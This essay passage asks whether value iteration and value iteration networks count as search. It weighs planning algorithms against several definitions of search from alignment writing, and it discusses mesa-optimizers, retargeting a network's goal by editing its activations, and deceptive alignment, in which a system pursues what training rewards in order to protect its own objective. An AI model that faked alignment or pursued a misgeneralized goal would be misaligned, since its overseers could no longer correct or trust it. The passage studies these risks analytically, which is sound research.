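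Working backward from the goal doesn't distinguish value iteration from search either. LaValle's *2.3.1.1 Backward value iteration* notes that value iteration and the search methods both have forward and backward versions, and it presents backward value iteration first because the notation is simpler. Forward value iteration computes the cost of reaching each state from the agent's starting state.

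When steps have different costs, the counterpart of value iteration is the Bellman–Ford algorithm. In its backward form, it gives the goal a cost of 0 and every other cell an infinite cost. It then repeatedly checks every connection and lowers a cell's cost whenever a route through a neighbour would have a lower cost. Value iteration makes the same comparisons if it starts from the same costs on a map where every move has a certain outcome.

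Dijkstra's algorithm makes fewer of these comparisons because it chooses their order. It keeps the cells it has reached in a queue, sorted by the cost of the best route found so far, and always finishes the lowest-cost cell first. As LaValle explains in *Dijkstra's algorithm*, that cell's cost must already be optimal, since any lower-cost route to it would have to pass through another cell in the queue, and all of those have higher costs. The algorithm therefore never has to return to a finished cell.

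Sorting the queue saves work, but it isn't needed to find optimal plans. *2.3.3 Dijkstra Revisited* describes a more general algorithm that puts a finished state back in the queue if a better route to it turns up. With finitely many states, this algorithm finds optimal plans for any queue order, including breadth-first and last-in, first-out.

Value iteration has no queue, so it wastes updates. In the 20-cell corridor, 20 sweeps make 400 cell updates, and only 20 of them change a value. In the tenth sweep, nine cells already have their final values, ten are still too far from the goal to change, and one changes. LaValle (2020), in *10.2.3 Graph Search Methods*, identifies both kinds of wasted update and considers extending graph search methods, including Dijkstra's algorithm, as an alternative.

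LaValle thus uses "graph search" for something other than value iteration, and he counts Dijkstra's algorithm as search. Bonet and Hansen instead class Dijkstra's algorithm and Bellman–Ford with value iteration, as "simple dynamic programming". Usage among planning researchers therefore doesn't settle the question. But if Dijkstra's algorithm is search and value iteration isn't, the distinction must depend on the order and number of the comparisons, because the comparisons themselves are the same on a map where every move has a certain outcome.

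### How planners add guidance

Bonet and Hansen count an algorithm as dynamic programming if it solves an equation like Bellman's and stores the answers to subproblems for reuse. They count it as heuristic search if it avoids work on irrelevant states by working out which states the agent can reach from a given start state and by using an admissible cost estimate, meaning one that is never higher than the true cost. A* satisfies both definitions, but value iteration satisfies only the first. They therefore claim only that value iteration does the same job as heuristic search without the guidance.

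The best evidence for this is that researchers have turned value iteration into heuristic search without changing the update. Barto, Bradtke and Singh introduced real-time dynamic programming, or RTDP, in *Learning to act using real-time dynamic-programming* (1995). RTDP runs a series of trials, each of which begins at the start state. At every state along the way, the program does the following:

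1. For each action, it adds the action's cost to the average value of the states that might follow.
2. It picks the action with the lowest total and makes that total the state's new value.
3. It takes the action, in the real world or in simulation, and moves to whatever state results.

The trial ends at the goal. The second step is an ordinary Bellman update in terms of costs, but RTDP applies it only to states the agent visits. States without a stored value get an admissible cost estimate instead. If some policy is certain to reach the goal and every step has a positive cost, the values converge to the optimal ones on all states that an agent can reach from the start by acting optimally. Bonet and Hansen remark that one such update "corresponds to a one-step lookahead search". If that is right, a sweep of value iteration performs a one-step search from every cell.

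Suppose the agent starts in cell 17 of the 20-cell corridor, each step costs 1, and the estimate for each cell is its true distance from the goal. A step right from cell 17 scores 1 + 3 = 4 and a step left scores 1 + 5 = 6, so the agent goes right. It reaches the goal after four updates, and the program never updates the other 16 cells.

Now suppose every estimate is 0, which is still admissible. Both actions score 1 at first, and the program has to break the tie at random. If the agent goes left, cell 17 has the value 1 and the cells further left are still 0, so left keeps looking better until the agent hits the wall at the far end. Starting from the agent's position therefore saves little in this case unless the program also has a useful cost estimate.

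*Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, compares RTDP with value iteration on a larger problem, in which a car must get round a bend and across a finish line in as few moves as possible. The car can reach 9,115 states, but only 599 of them can occur when it drives optimally from the starting line. Value iteration took 252,784 updates to converge, while RTDP took 127,600 to reach a stable finishing time. All values started at 0, so RTDP began without an informative estimate of the moves remaining. Even so, it never updated about 290 states, and it updated about 80% of all states ten times or fewer.

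However, the comparison exaggerates the difference. Sutton and Barto tested the policy after every sweep of value iteration and found that it was already close to optimal after 136,725 updates. Many of the remaining updates refined the values without changing the car's driving much.

Hansen and Zilberstein developed LAO*, which adds guidance by building a graph outward from the start state. A* finds a single route, which isn't enough when actions have uncertain outcomes. AO*, which predates LAO*, finds plans that branch depending on the outcome, but it can't handle plans that return to an earlier state. LAO* can find policies with such loops, which a good policy needs in a windy corridor because the agent may have to repeat a step after the wind pushes it back.

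It alternates between two steps. In the forward step, the program follows the best partial policy found so far to states at the edge of the graph and adds the successors of one or more of them, with a cost estimate for each successor. In the backward step, it revises the values of earlier states to account for these additions. Because the graph can contain loops, one pass may not be enough, so this step needs a full dynamic programming method. Röger and Keller (2018), in *Planning and Optimization*, note that the original version used policy iteration, which is closely related to value iteration, and that using value iteration instead gives a variant.

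*Iterative Bounding LAO* (2010) describes the computation required for this backward step as the algorithm's main drawback. An improved version adds successors at every edge state of the current best policy, then makes only one Bellman update per state before moving forward again. Bonet and Hansen report that it finds a good solution as quickly as RTDP and converges to an optimal one much faster. Value iteration can therefore serve as a component of LAO*, which planning researchers readily call a search algorithm. The forward step selects the states to consider, and the Bellman updates determine which actions look best.

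An algorithm can also guide its updates by working backward from the goal. Prioritized sweeping keeps a queue of the states whose values are likely to change most and updates those first. In the corridor, it would start with the cell next to the goal and work back, avoiding most of the 380 updates that change nothing.

Van Seijen and Sutton tested a version of this in *Planning by Prioritized Sweeping with Small Backups* (2013). An agent had to learn its way through a maze in which a step could land it in any of up to 15 cells. One program ran value iteration to convergence after every step. Another ran a single cycle of prioritized updates per step, and the agent did almost as well over 200 episodes, although value iteration took more than 400 times as long per step. Prioritized sweeping has the selectivity that value iteration lacks, but it isn't heuristic search in Bonet and Hansen's sense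 because it has no start state and no estimate of the distance to the goal.

### Sutton and Barto's account of why deeper search helps

Sutton and Barto class both dynamic programming and heuristic search as state-space planning methods, which in their account all compute values by applying updates to the transitions that a model predicts. The methods differ in the kind of update, the order of the updates and how long they keep the results. Value iteration updates every state and keeps the values. They describe heuristic search as updating only the states in its tree and discarding the values once it has picked an action.

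They illustrate the point by showing how to build a tree search out of one-step updates. The four-step tree for the four-cell corridor has 15 nodes where the agent still has a move to make. Applying one Bellman update to each of them, working from the bottom up, gives the root the same value as listing all 16 branches.

This leads to an explanation of why programs usually choose better moves when they search deeper. Sutton and Barto argue that a deep search consists of one-step updates, so looking several steps ahead doesn't give a program anything that those updates can't. Deeper search helps because it concentrates the updates on the states that may come immediately after the current one. A chess program, for example, can store values for the millions of positions it meets when looking ahead from the current one.

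If this is right, value iteration and tree search differ mainly in where the program spends its computation. That supports the uninformed-search view, but not conclusively, because some series of Bellman updates may not be searches even if tree search consists of such updates. Sutton and Barto's textbook calls state-space planning a search, but it also uses "search" for something that dynamic programming avoids. It says that dynamic programming is exponentially faster than any direct search through policies, which would have to examine every policy to guarantee finding the best. The 20-cell corridor has 2²⁰ policies, since each cell can be assigned left or right, and value iteration finds the best one without going through them all. The technical relationship between the methods is better evidence for the view than the textbook's wording.

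### Can a method that updates everything be searching?

An obvious objection is that value iteration doesn't choose what to update next. It updates every cell in every sweep, regardless of the results of the last sweep or where the agent is, whereas someone searching a house for keys decides which room to try next.

Defenders of the view can reply that this makes value iteration uninformed and wasteful, as they already claim. Breadth-first search is also uninformed, and it explores a dead end as readily as the corridor that leads to the target. Bonet and Hansen note that an estimate of 0 for every state is admissible when all costs are positive, and that A* with this estimate amounts to breadth-first search when step costs are equal. Removing the guidance makes A* slower, but it is still a search algorithm.

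The reply needs more support, because breadth-first search is more selective than value iteration. It keeps a frontier, a record of the cells it has just reached, and visits only their unvisited neighbours next. Value iteration keeps no such record, but a small change to the program supplies one. After the first sweep, the program can skip any cell whose value can't change because none of the values it depends on changed in the previous sweep. Every sweep still produces the same values, but the number of cell updates in the 20-cell corridor falls from 400 to 57. The cells it still updates lie on either side of the one that has just changed, so they follow the frontier of a breadth-first search. It would be odd to count the modified program as search but not the original, since the only calculations it skips are ones that have no effect.

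So lack of selectivity is not a good reason to deny that value iteration is search if one accepts that a breadth-first search over a whole map is search. Some people could reject that premise, saying that a program that finds the distance from every cell to the goal is measuring the map, and that searching requires a particular agent with a starting place. Bonet and Hansen draw a similar contrast between methods that solve the problem for every starting state and methods that work from one. This position is consistent, but it makes search depend on how many starting points the answer covers, so a breadth-first search that stops at the agent's cell would no longer count as search if it continued to the edge of the map.

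The comparison with breadth-first search also has limits. Suppose that a step right succeeds only 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The cell next to the goal then gets the value 0.8 in the first sweep, 0.944 in the second and 0.970 in the third. Its value approaches 0.976 but never reaches it, so the cells don't reach their final values in breadth-first order. The comparison also fits poorly when a map has small rewards in many places, because there is no single goal from which a search could start.

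The derivation from exhaustive enumeration still works in both cases. The program would have to list conditional plans, which specify what to do after each possible outcome, but n sweeps would still give the value of the best n-step plan. The case for calling value iteration a form of search is therefore stronger if it rests on enumeration than on breadth-first search.

A wave of activity that spreads out from the goal inside a trained network is weak evidence of search. Water poured into a maze at the goal also reaches nearby cells before distant ones, and it isn't searching. In a gated path planning network, information can travel only a limited distance per round, so such a wave could appear whatever the network computes. Applying the argument from enumeration would require evidence that the network's updates compare what different actions lead to and pass on the better result.

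## The view that search is whatever turns a goal into a plan

The case for uninformed search depends on how value iteration works, but another view defines search only by what goes in and what comes out. John Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) defines a general-purpose search process as one that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. We check whether the process is doing this by looking at the plan's consequences, but the process itself doesn't have to examine consequences or do anything else in particular.

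Value iteration easily meets this definition. When the goal moves to the other end of the corridor, the program returns a new policy, and following that policy from any cell produces a plan. A value iteration network (VIN) outputs only one move at a time, so the agent has to run it again after each move to produce a route. This difference seems minor if the definition requires only that a goal goes in and a route comes out.

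### Why A* doesn't list whole routes

Wentworth was responding to people who pictured search as "babble and prune", generating candidate solutions and discarding the bad ones. He points out that people rarely plan this way. Someone who needs groceries but has a full calendar first looks for a free hour, then picks a shop near wherever they will be at that time. They may then move the trip to the end of the day so that the frozen food doesn't melt. They use each constraint to rule out many trips at once and never compare complete trips.

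He argues that standard route-finding algorithms don't write out many complete routes and score them either. A program that uses A* to plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle finds routes from Los Angeles to places along the way, such as Sacramento or Portland, and uses a cost estimate to decide which of these smaller problems to work on next.

This weakens one reason for doubting that value iteration is search, namely that it never holds a list of candidate routes. For most of its run, A* has no complete route either, only partial routes from the start that the program can read back. Value iteration similarly stores enough to recover partial routes to the goal. Once C's value has settled, following the highest values from C gives the rest of the route. Wentworth also lists storing the answers to common subproblems among the tricks that speed up search, and a value map is a store of such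 answers.

However, value iteration lacks a feature he considers important. A search process can call itself on a subproblem with a new goal, for example by looking for a route to Sacramento while planning a route to Seattle. He expects training to favour retargetable search partly because these recursive calls require it. In value iteration, the subproblems differ in where the agent starts and how many steps remain, but they all have the same goal. A VIN never generates a new goal. It can plan for different goals because its training maps had goals in different places.

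### The objection about lookup tables

In an online discussion of the same definition, another participant objected that it was far too broad. It seemed to include lookup tables and every other way of solving a problem. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods that work only for a small number of problems, because search is about general problem solving. (The next section takes up the related complaint that it would include solving equations by matrix elimination.)

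The reply excludes small tables but not large ones. A large enough table could list the best move for every possible 8×8 map. If the agent and the goal are in different cells and each of the other 62 cells is either free or blocked, the table needs about 1.9 × 10²² entries. It would perfectly solve every 8×8 problem that a VIN can handle. If the inner workings don't matter, it is hard to see why the table wouldn't count as search.

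No one could build this table, and Wentworth's argument about training may explain why no network would learn it. The fewer parameters a solution needs, the more parameters can vary without spoiling it. Compact solutions therefore occupy more of the space that training explores, so training is more likely to find them. When the training problems are varied enough, a compact solution has to use general methods. Tamar and colleagues' grid VIN is certainly too small to be a table. Their description of the architecture implies about 4,300 weights, excluding bias terms.

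But size doesn't rule out the plain convolutional network that Tamar and colleagues used for comparison. Its convolutional layers have about 250,000 weights, which is also far too few for a table, yet it did almost as well as the VIN on new 8×8 maps. They call this network "reactive" and believe that what it learned differs from planning. But it takes in a goal and usually produces a route, so under Wentworth's definition it is a good search process on small maps and a worse one on large maps. Someone who holds this view should accept that consequence. The definition then counts a VIN as search, but it also counts the networks that the VIN's designers wanted to improve on.

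### How broad the range of goals must be

Wentworth doesn't say how general a planner must be to count as search. His main example of a general-purpose planner is a colleague whose tasks included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad before Christmas and moderating online debates. At the other extreme, he calls A* retargetable because it accepts any start and end point in a graph. VINs and GPPNs are much closer to A* than to the colleague, and once trained they are narrower than value iteration, the algorithm that inspired them.

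| What changes | Value iteration as a program | A trained VIN or GPPN |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's position | Works | Works |
| The goal cell | Works | Works |
| The layout of obstacles | Works | Works |
| How the agent can move | Works with the new transitions | Needs new training |
| The format of the map | Works once someone translates it into states and transitions | Needs new training, and often a new design |
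| The kind of goal | Works if rewards can express it | Has no input for it |

Lee and colleagues tested three rules of movement and trained separate networks for each. When the agent had to turn before moving in a new direction, the goal included the direction it should end up facing, so they gave the goal map four layers instead of one. In another experiment, they replaced the map with screenshots from the game Doom, four for each cell, and trained the networks on those.

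Tamar and colleagues also had to adapt the VIN design to each kind of task. In one task, a particle with mass and momentum had to reach a target while forces pushed it around. The planning block made a rough plan on a 16×16 grid, and further layers turned part of the value map into forces. On new layouts, the particle ended up 0.35 from the target on average, compared with 0.59 for a convolutional network. The same design idea worked on grids, photographs and moving particles, but no single trained network covered all of these tasks.

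A value iteration network (VIN) is most restricted in the kind of goal it can take. Its goal map can mark a cell to reach, but it can't represent the goal of visiting A and then B. The best move from a cell would then depend on whether the agent had already visited A, and a VIN has only one value per cell. An ordinary program can handle this by giving each cell two values, one for before the visit to A and one for after, but a trained VIN can't add the second set itself.

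So the two networks are retargetable within one narrow family of problems. That is enough to say they search in the sense that a route finder does, but it falls far short of the general-purpose planning Wentworth expects in advanced systems.

### The 2019 definition, clause by clause

Wentworth presents his notion of search as the one that matters for the argument about mesa-optimizers. His account of why training favours compact, general solutions follows Hubinger and colleagues. Their 2019 definition, however, concerns internal structure. It requires an internal process, a space that the process searches and an explicitly represented objective. Under that definition, the giant table can be distinguished from a planning program that behaves identically, but under Wentworth's the two have to be classified the same way.

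A VIN clearly has an internal process. On a 16×16 map it runs 20 rounds over 256 cells, so it picks the highest of ten channels 5,120 times before it outputs one move. A GPPN also runs many rounds for each decision. Requiring an internal process excludes bottle caps but little else, since every deep network does a lot of internal computation.

The search space is harder to identify. Hubinger and colleagues allow it to consist of "possible outputs", and a VIN scores eight possible moves before choosing one. But an image classifier also scores its possible outputs, and Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers are not, in general, optimizers, so scoring possible outputs can't be enough to make a system an optimizer.

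The space of policies is a better candidate for what is being searched, since every value map implies a policy. A VIN holds only one value map at a time, but that doesn't rule out search by the standard Hubinger and colleagues use. They say that learning algorithms search through possible network weights, and their usual example is gradient descent, which keeps a single set of weights and repeatedly improves it.

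The analogy is imperfect because value iteration improves its values rather than its policy. Suppose one route gives a reward of 1 on the first step and 10 on the third, while another gives only 2, on the second step. With a discount of 0.9, the first route has the higher value after one sweep. The second route leads by 1.8 to 1 after two sweeps, and the first leads again by 9.1 to 1.8 after three, so the implied policy gets worse before it gets better. A process that improved policies directly and checked each one against the objective would not have switched to the second route. Whether a VIN meets this clause therefore depends on whether moving through policies as a by-product of updating values counts as searching them.

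The case for counting a GPPN as search is weaker because its vectors needn't contain values, so the middle of its computation may not imply a policy. Its final layer does produce a policy, but so does the final layer of a network that doesn't plan.

The VIN fits the last clause well because its reward map is a separate array that a researcher can print, read and change. Few trained networks have anything that fits "explicitly represented" so well. A GPPN may also represent an objective, but we can't tell where from its architecture.

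Under an exact reading, the VIN thus probably meets the definition, with most of the doubt about the second clause. Whether the GPPN meets it can't be determined without studying its trained weights. Researchers have also claimed to have found a mesa-optimizer in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, which a later section examines.

### Whether the objective belongs to the network

Even if a VIN is an optimizer, it may not be the kind that worried Hubinger and colleagues, who were interested in optimizers that training finds, with objectives the programmers did not specify. They describe TreeQN, a network with a small tree search built into it, as an optimizer "by design". A VIN's planning loop is also built in by design, so it is not evidence that training tends to produce planners.

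The objective is more complicated, because two things determine it. One is the location of the goal, which the designers supply as an input for each map and the network discards when the next map arrives. A car's navigation system likewise receives an address from the driver, and we wouldn't say it has acquired a desire to go there.

The other is the rule that turns a map into rewards. A VIN learns this rule, and training could have produced a different one. If steep slopes in the Mars photographs nearly always cast shadows, a VIN might learn to penalise shadows. When the sun was in a different position and shadows fell on flat ground, it would plan efficient detours around them. This is the same kind of failure as in the red-door example.

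Nie and colleagues fixed the rewards of their capability iteration network by hand, so its estimates of which moves were possible could be wrong, but it could not learn different rewards, as a VIN can. I therefore think that a VIN learns its reward rule but is given its goal location, and that only the rule is a candidate for a mesa-objective.

### Retargeting the search

If a system has a retargetable search process, someone who finds the part that specifies the goal could change the goal. Wentworth proposed aligning AI systems this way in another 2022 post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, and called the method "Just Retarget the Search". Researchers would first look inside the trained system for its own concept of what they want it to pursue, such as what the user intends. They would then find the search process and set its goal input to that concept.

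If this worked, it would remove the risk that training had given the system the wrong objective, because the researchers would set the objective themselves. They would still have to choose a good one. Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where aiming at almost the right target could be disastrous. He also assumes that the system has concepts that correspond to human ones and that it contains a retargetable search process, and either assumption could be wrong.

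Changing the goal is trivial in a VIN. A researcher can move the 1 in the goal map, or overwrite the reward map without changing the input. In exact value iteration, the researcher can even do this partway through the computation. Later sweeps use the new rewards, and the effect of the old values fades because convergence doesn't depend on the starting values. In the GPPN that Lee and colleagues tested, changing the goal halfway through would require rewriting the vectors of many cells without knowing what their entries mean.

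One commenter on Wentworth's post doubted that capable systems would be as easy to redirect to a new goal as a VIN. A program that plans well in a hard domain needs good guidance for its search, and training would probably tailor that guidance to the original goal. Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program. Making it maximise the number of its pawns instead of winning would require changing more than the goal, because its methods for judging which positions are promising would be wrong for the new purpose and its tables of solved endgames would be useless.

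Wentworth answers that guidance usually depends more on the environment than on the goal. A planner can often generate guidance by ignoring some constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the goal, which can serve as an estimate of the remaining path length for any goal in the maze. Similarly, someone short of time will do well to look for a free slot first, whether planning a holiday or a trip to the dentist.

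This dispute does not arise for value iteration, which has no guidance to replace. Value iteration treats every cell alike, which makes it slow but easy to retarget. VINs are therefore a favourable case for the method and a poor guide to whether it would work on stronger systems. The Stockfish example suggests that pressure for efficiency tends to make systems harder to retarget.

The same discussion also covered the problem of which goal to change. A system might use search as a tool, giving it one subgoal after another. Changing the tool's goal would then either break the system or leave untouched the part that chooses the subgoals. Wentworth replied that researchers should change the goal only in the outermost search call, which pursues the overall goal, and let the system set subgoals as before. The commenter thought this design was plausible but still expected real systems to rely mostly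 on specialised knowledge, with search playing a minor role.

### A maze-solving network with an editable goal

VINs are easy to retarget because their designers gave them a place for the goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for such a place in a network without a built-in planner. Other researchers had used reinforcement learning to train this convolutional network, which has 15 layers and 3.5 million parameters, to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 region.

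When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes forked. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances predicted which way it would go with 82.4% accuracy. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after controlling for the number of steps. A planner that computed exact values would choose based on the number of steps, not the straight-line distance, so this is some evidence that the network was doing something else.

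Halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues looked at plots and found 11 channels with high values near the cheese, wherever it was. To test whether the agent used this information, they ran the network on one maze while replacing the 11 channels with their values from another maze. The agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

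Next they tried to steer the agent directly. They removed the cheese and set one number in channel 55 to 5.5, at the position corresponding to a square they chose. The agent often went to that part of the maze, even though they had changed only one of 32,768 numbers.

They measured the effect by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the direct path to the chosen square. Over all the squares of 13×13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These figures are per-step probabilities, not success rates. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the agent would follow the whole path only about 1.3% of the time, although it could still reach the square by a detour. The averages also include squares on the way to the top-right corner, which the agent tended to visit without any edit.

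The edits worked less well for squares far from that route. Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked better than any edit, so Mini and colleagues concluded that the network had further ways of tracking the cheese that they hadn't found. The pull towards the corner was a separate goal, and editing the cheese channels didn't remove it. These findings are a problem for the plan to retarget the search, which needs the goal to be stored in a single place, because this network stored the cheese goal in at least 11 places and also had a competing goal.

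It is also unclear whether the edits changed the agent's goal or its perception. In a related experiment, the researchers subtracted the difference that the cheese made to the network's activity, and the agent often behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Setting a number in channel 55 may similarly make the network register cheese where there is none. That would be like moving the goal in a VIN's input, which does not change the learned rule about what to approach.

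The results show that a network can be partially retargetable even when no one has found a search process in it. Nobody identified how this network gets from the position of the cheese to a move, so the results don't establish that it searches in the 2019 sense.

A later paper, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), studies models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In scenes with several possible goals, the experimenters replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length. They then copied in the activity that the real instruction had produced at one layer, and this was enough to restore the choice of goal in four models. Because the filler gave the robot no goal, the experiment didn't test whether an edit can override an instruction that the robot has already received, which is closer to what retargeting a misaligned system would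 require.

Finding the right thing to edit is still difficult in general. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, discusses flaws in a well-known technique for editing what a model has learned and takes them as a sign that researchers have not yet found the right components to change.

### Which safety arguments need search

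The worry that a system will competently pursue the wrong objective applies whatever algorithm the system uses. The maze agent went skilfully to the top-right corner when its trainers wanted it to find the cheese, and that would be equally wrong whether it used tree search, value propagation or a large set of stored rules. The problem is that the agent still navigates well when its goal differs from the intended one. Retargetability makes this failure more likely, because a system that can reach many goals can also reach the wrong ones.

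To retarget the search as a safety method, researchers must also be able to find the goal in the system, and changing it there must change everything the system does in pursuit of that goal. A VIN meets both conditions, and the maze agent meets them only in part. A GPPN meets them at its input, but it is unknown whether they hold deeper in the network. The method doesn't require the system to list and compare plans, so repeated local updates that read their goal from a known place are as suitable as A*.

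Wentworth also suggests that a system might improve suddenly if training produced general-purpose search. That argument requires the system to handle a broad range of goals, not just to switch between goals. For example, a network that can reach any cell of a maze can switch goals, but that ability would not help it moderate a debate.

Hubinger and colleagues also worry about deceptive alignment, in which a system works out what its training rewards and pursues that for the time being to protect a different objective of its own. This requires an objective that lasts from one task to the next and some understanding of its own training. A VIN's goal location lasts for one map. Its reward rule does last, but the network has no way to represent the fact that it is in training, whether or not we call its updates "search".

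## The view that solving for values is not search

Wentworth's definition counts any sufficiently general method that turns a goal into a plan, which makes it hard to say what a planner that doesn't search would look like. In an exchange with Wentworth, Ivan Vendrov complained that the definition would even include the textbook method for solving linear equations. In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022), Vendrov uses "search" much more narrowly, for a process that "evaluates a number of candidates before returning the best one". Under this definition, there is a good case that value iteration doesn't search, because it solves an equation and produces no complete plan until someone derives one from the solution.

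### Vendrov's spectrum

Vendrov considers a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. He puts A* and gradient descent at the high end because they typically evaluate millions of candidates on realistic problems. People solving problems are lower, because they may evaluate only a few dozen possibilities and otherwise rely on abstractions and analogies. Gauss–Jordan elimination is at the low end. It solves linear equations by adding and subtracting multiples of them until each contains a single unknown. Given x + y = 10 and x − y = 4, subtracting the second equation from the first leaves 2y = 6, so y is 3 and x is 7. The method never tries any other pair of numbers, and Vendrov finds it "quite strange" to call it a search algorithm.

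Vendrov needed the narrow meaning of "search" for an argument about training. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that training may favour search because a short search procedure can replace a long list of stored responses. Vendrov answers that gradient descent doesn't select strongly for short programs. He argues that it optimises the use of a fixed amount of computation, such as 50 sequential steps with 100 million multiplications and additions in each, and that evaluating candidates uses computation that could have gone into a better policy. He accepts that training might produce an inner search in agents that face randomised mazes, where there are few regularities to exploit.

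This argument depends on search requiring a lot of computation, and value iteration requires little. In the 20-cell corridor, it needed 800 action evaluations, while listing every sequence needed about 21 million. A network with a fixed compute budget could therefore plan by value iteration even if it couldn't list candidates. If value iteration isn't search, Vendrov could be right that networks rarely learn to search, but this would do little to reassure anyone worried about networks that plan towards the wrong goal. Another participant in the discussion similarly complained that it isn't very interesting for alignment if models don't learn search in the narrow sense.

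### Selection and control

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, had already drawn a related distinction in *Selection vs Control* (2019). A selection process constructs an option, gets feedback on how good it is, and tries again. His main example is simulated annealing, an optimisation method that repeatedly alters a candidate solution and accepts changes for the worse less often as it runs. In selection, the quality of an option doesn't depend on what the process tried before, and only the final output matters. A control process gets a single attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile flies one path, and every adjustment affects where it can go next.

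An agent walking through a maze is a control process, but the computation that steers it might still be a selection process. Demski describes chess programs this way. They have to play each game well, move by move, which they do by considering many moves internally and evaluating each one. He contrasts them with guided missiles, which can use a simple model of the world to track a target. He is not sure how real missiles work, but he suspects that any planning they do relies on explicit formulae. Such a missile would have a world model and an explicit objective, but it would not be a selection process and would fall outside the 2019 definition of an optimizer.

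A value iteration network (VIN) resembles this missile in some ways. It has a map, an explicit reward map and a fixed formula that turns them into moves. It doesn't construct a route, score it and try another. Unlike feedback on a fixed set of options, its action scores change as the computation goes on. In the four-cell corridor, a step right from A scores 0 in the first three sweeps and 0.729 in the fourth.

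However, Demski's discussion of game trees supports the opposite conclusion. A chess program can't measure a move's quality directly, because that would require working through every continuation to the end of the game. It estimates quality by looking for good moves in the positions that follow, then in the positions after those. Demski still counts this as selection. A Bellman update has the same structure, because it scores an action by the value of the next state, which depends on the best action there. Anyone who counts game-tree search as selection but not value iteration needs a further reason to treat them differently.

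Demski doesn't claim that his distinction is the only one worth making, and he suggests that it may separate two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. He also questions whether the definition of mesa-optimizers should exclude control processes. He thinks a powerful controller could be severely misaligned without any selection inside it, though the harm would not come from an explicitly planned "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it can safely stop doing so.

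### Value iteration as equation solving

Another reason for this view is that value iteration is a way of solving the Bellman equations, one for each cell. Each sweep puts the current guesses into the right-hand sides and takes the results as the next guesses. Because of the discount factor γ, the largest error after a sweep is at most γ times the largest error before it.

In the corridor, the largest error starts at 1 and falls to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 after the first three sweeps, exactly matching the bound, and then to 0 after the fourth.

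The starting guesses affect how long this takes but not the answer. Suppose all four cells start at 100. The values then fall by 10% in each sweep, and for most of that time the highest-scoring step from D is left, away from the goal. Even so, after 47 sweeps the values are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, as before.

A program can use the same bound to decide when to stop. If the last sweep changed no value by more than d, the next can change none by more than 0.9d, the one after by more than 0.81d, and so on. These limits add up to 9d, so no value is further than 9d from the correct one. The program can compute this limit without knowing the correct values or having another solution to compare with its own.

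All of this is typical of numerical methods for solving equations. Elimination finishes after a fixed number of steps, while value iteration may only get closer to the solution, but neither keeps a set of possible answers and picks the best. This is the main reason to place value iteration near the elimination end of Vendrov's spectrum.

One could reply that each value map is a candidate, which the next sweep tests and corrects. This would make almost every iterative method in numerical mathematics a search, including the repeated approximations a calculator might use to find a square root. But the reply does expose a weakness in the spectrum, because Vendrov puts gradient descent at the search end even though it also keeps correcting one set of numbers by a formula. Wentworth pointed out to him that almost none of the work in gradient descent comes from directly evaluating the consequences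 of actions.

Gradient descent still differs from dynamic programming in that every set of weights it passes through is a complete network with its own score on the training objective, whereas a half-finished value map gets no score for how much reward it would earn. The difference is small, since every value map also implies a policy that one could score. The narrow view would be more consistent if it moved gradient descent closer to the middle of the spectrum.

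### The equation for a fixed policy

The resemblance to elimination is closest when the agent has no choices to make. Under the policy "always move right", the corridor's equations are:

V(A) = 0.9 V(B)

V(B) = 0.9 V(C)

V(C) = 0.9 V(D)

V(D) = 1

These equations are linear, meaning each unknown is only multiplied by a constant and added to other terms. Substituting the last equation into the one above it gives V(C) = 0.9. Two more substitutions give V(B) = 0.81 and V(A) = 0.729, the same values the sweeps produced.

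If a step right in the corridor succeeds only 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it is, the equation for D becomes V(D) = 0.8 + 0.18 V(D). Repeated sweeps get ever closer to the answer without reaching it, while algebra gives 0.82 V(D) = 0.8, so V(D) is exactly 40/41. Both methods solve the same equation, so if the algebra isn't search, it would be strange for the sweeps to count as search merely because they are slower and less exact.

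But the full Bellman equation, unlike the equation for a fixed policy, has a maximum over actions. This makes it non-linear, because the best actions and the values depend on each other. Policy iteration, a method related to value iteration that appeared in the original version of LAO*, solves the linear equations for one policy, changes the policy wherever another action has a higher value, and repeats.

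Suppose policy iteration starts from "always move left" in the four-cell corridor and changes an action only when another is strictly better. Solving for the values the first time gives 0 for every cell, and the program changes only D's action to "move right". It changes C's action after the second solution, B's after the third and A's after the fourth. The fifth solution changes nothing. The program has constructed and evaluated five of the sixteen possible complete policies.

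Policy iteration fits Demski's description of selection better than value iteration does, since it builds a whole policy, gets feedback on it and builds a better one. On the narrow view, therefore, two closely related algorithms with the same output differ in how much they search. That is an acceptable result for a definition based on internal structure. Policy iteration also shows that one method can both solve equations and select, so proving that a planner solves equations doesn't rule out that it also selects.

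### Optimal behaviour from a linear equation

Emanuel Todorov identified a class of problems in which the best behaviour can be found without comparing actions at any point, unlike in policy iteration. He introduced these problems in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* and developed the method further in *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (2009).

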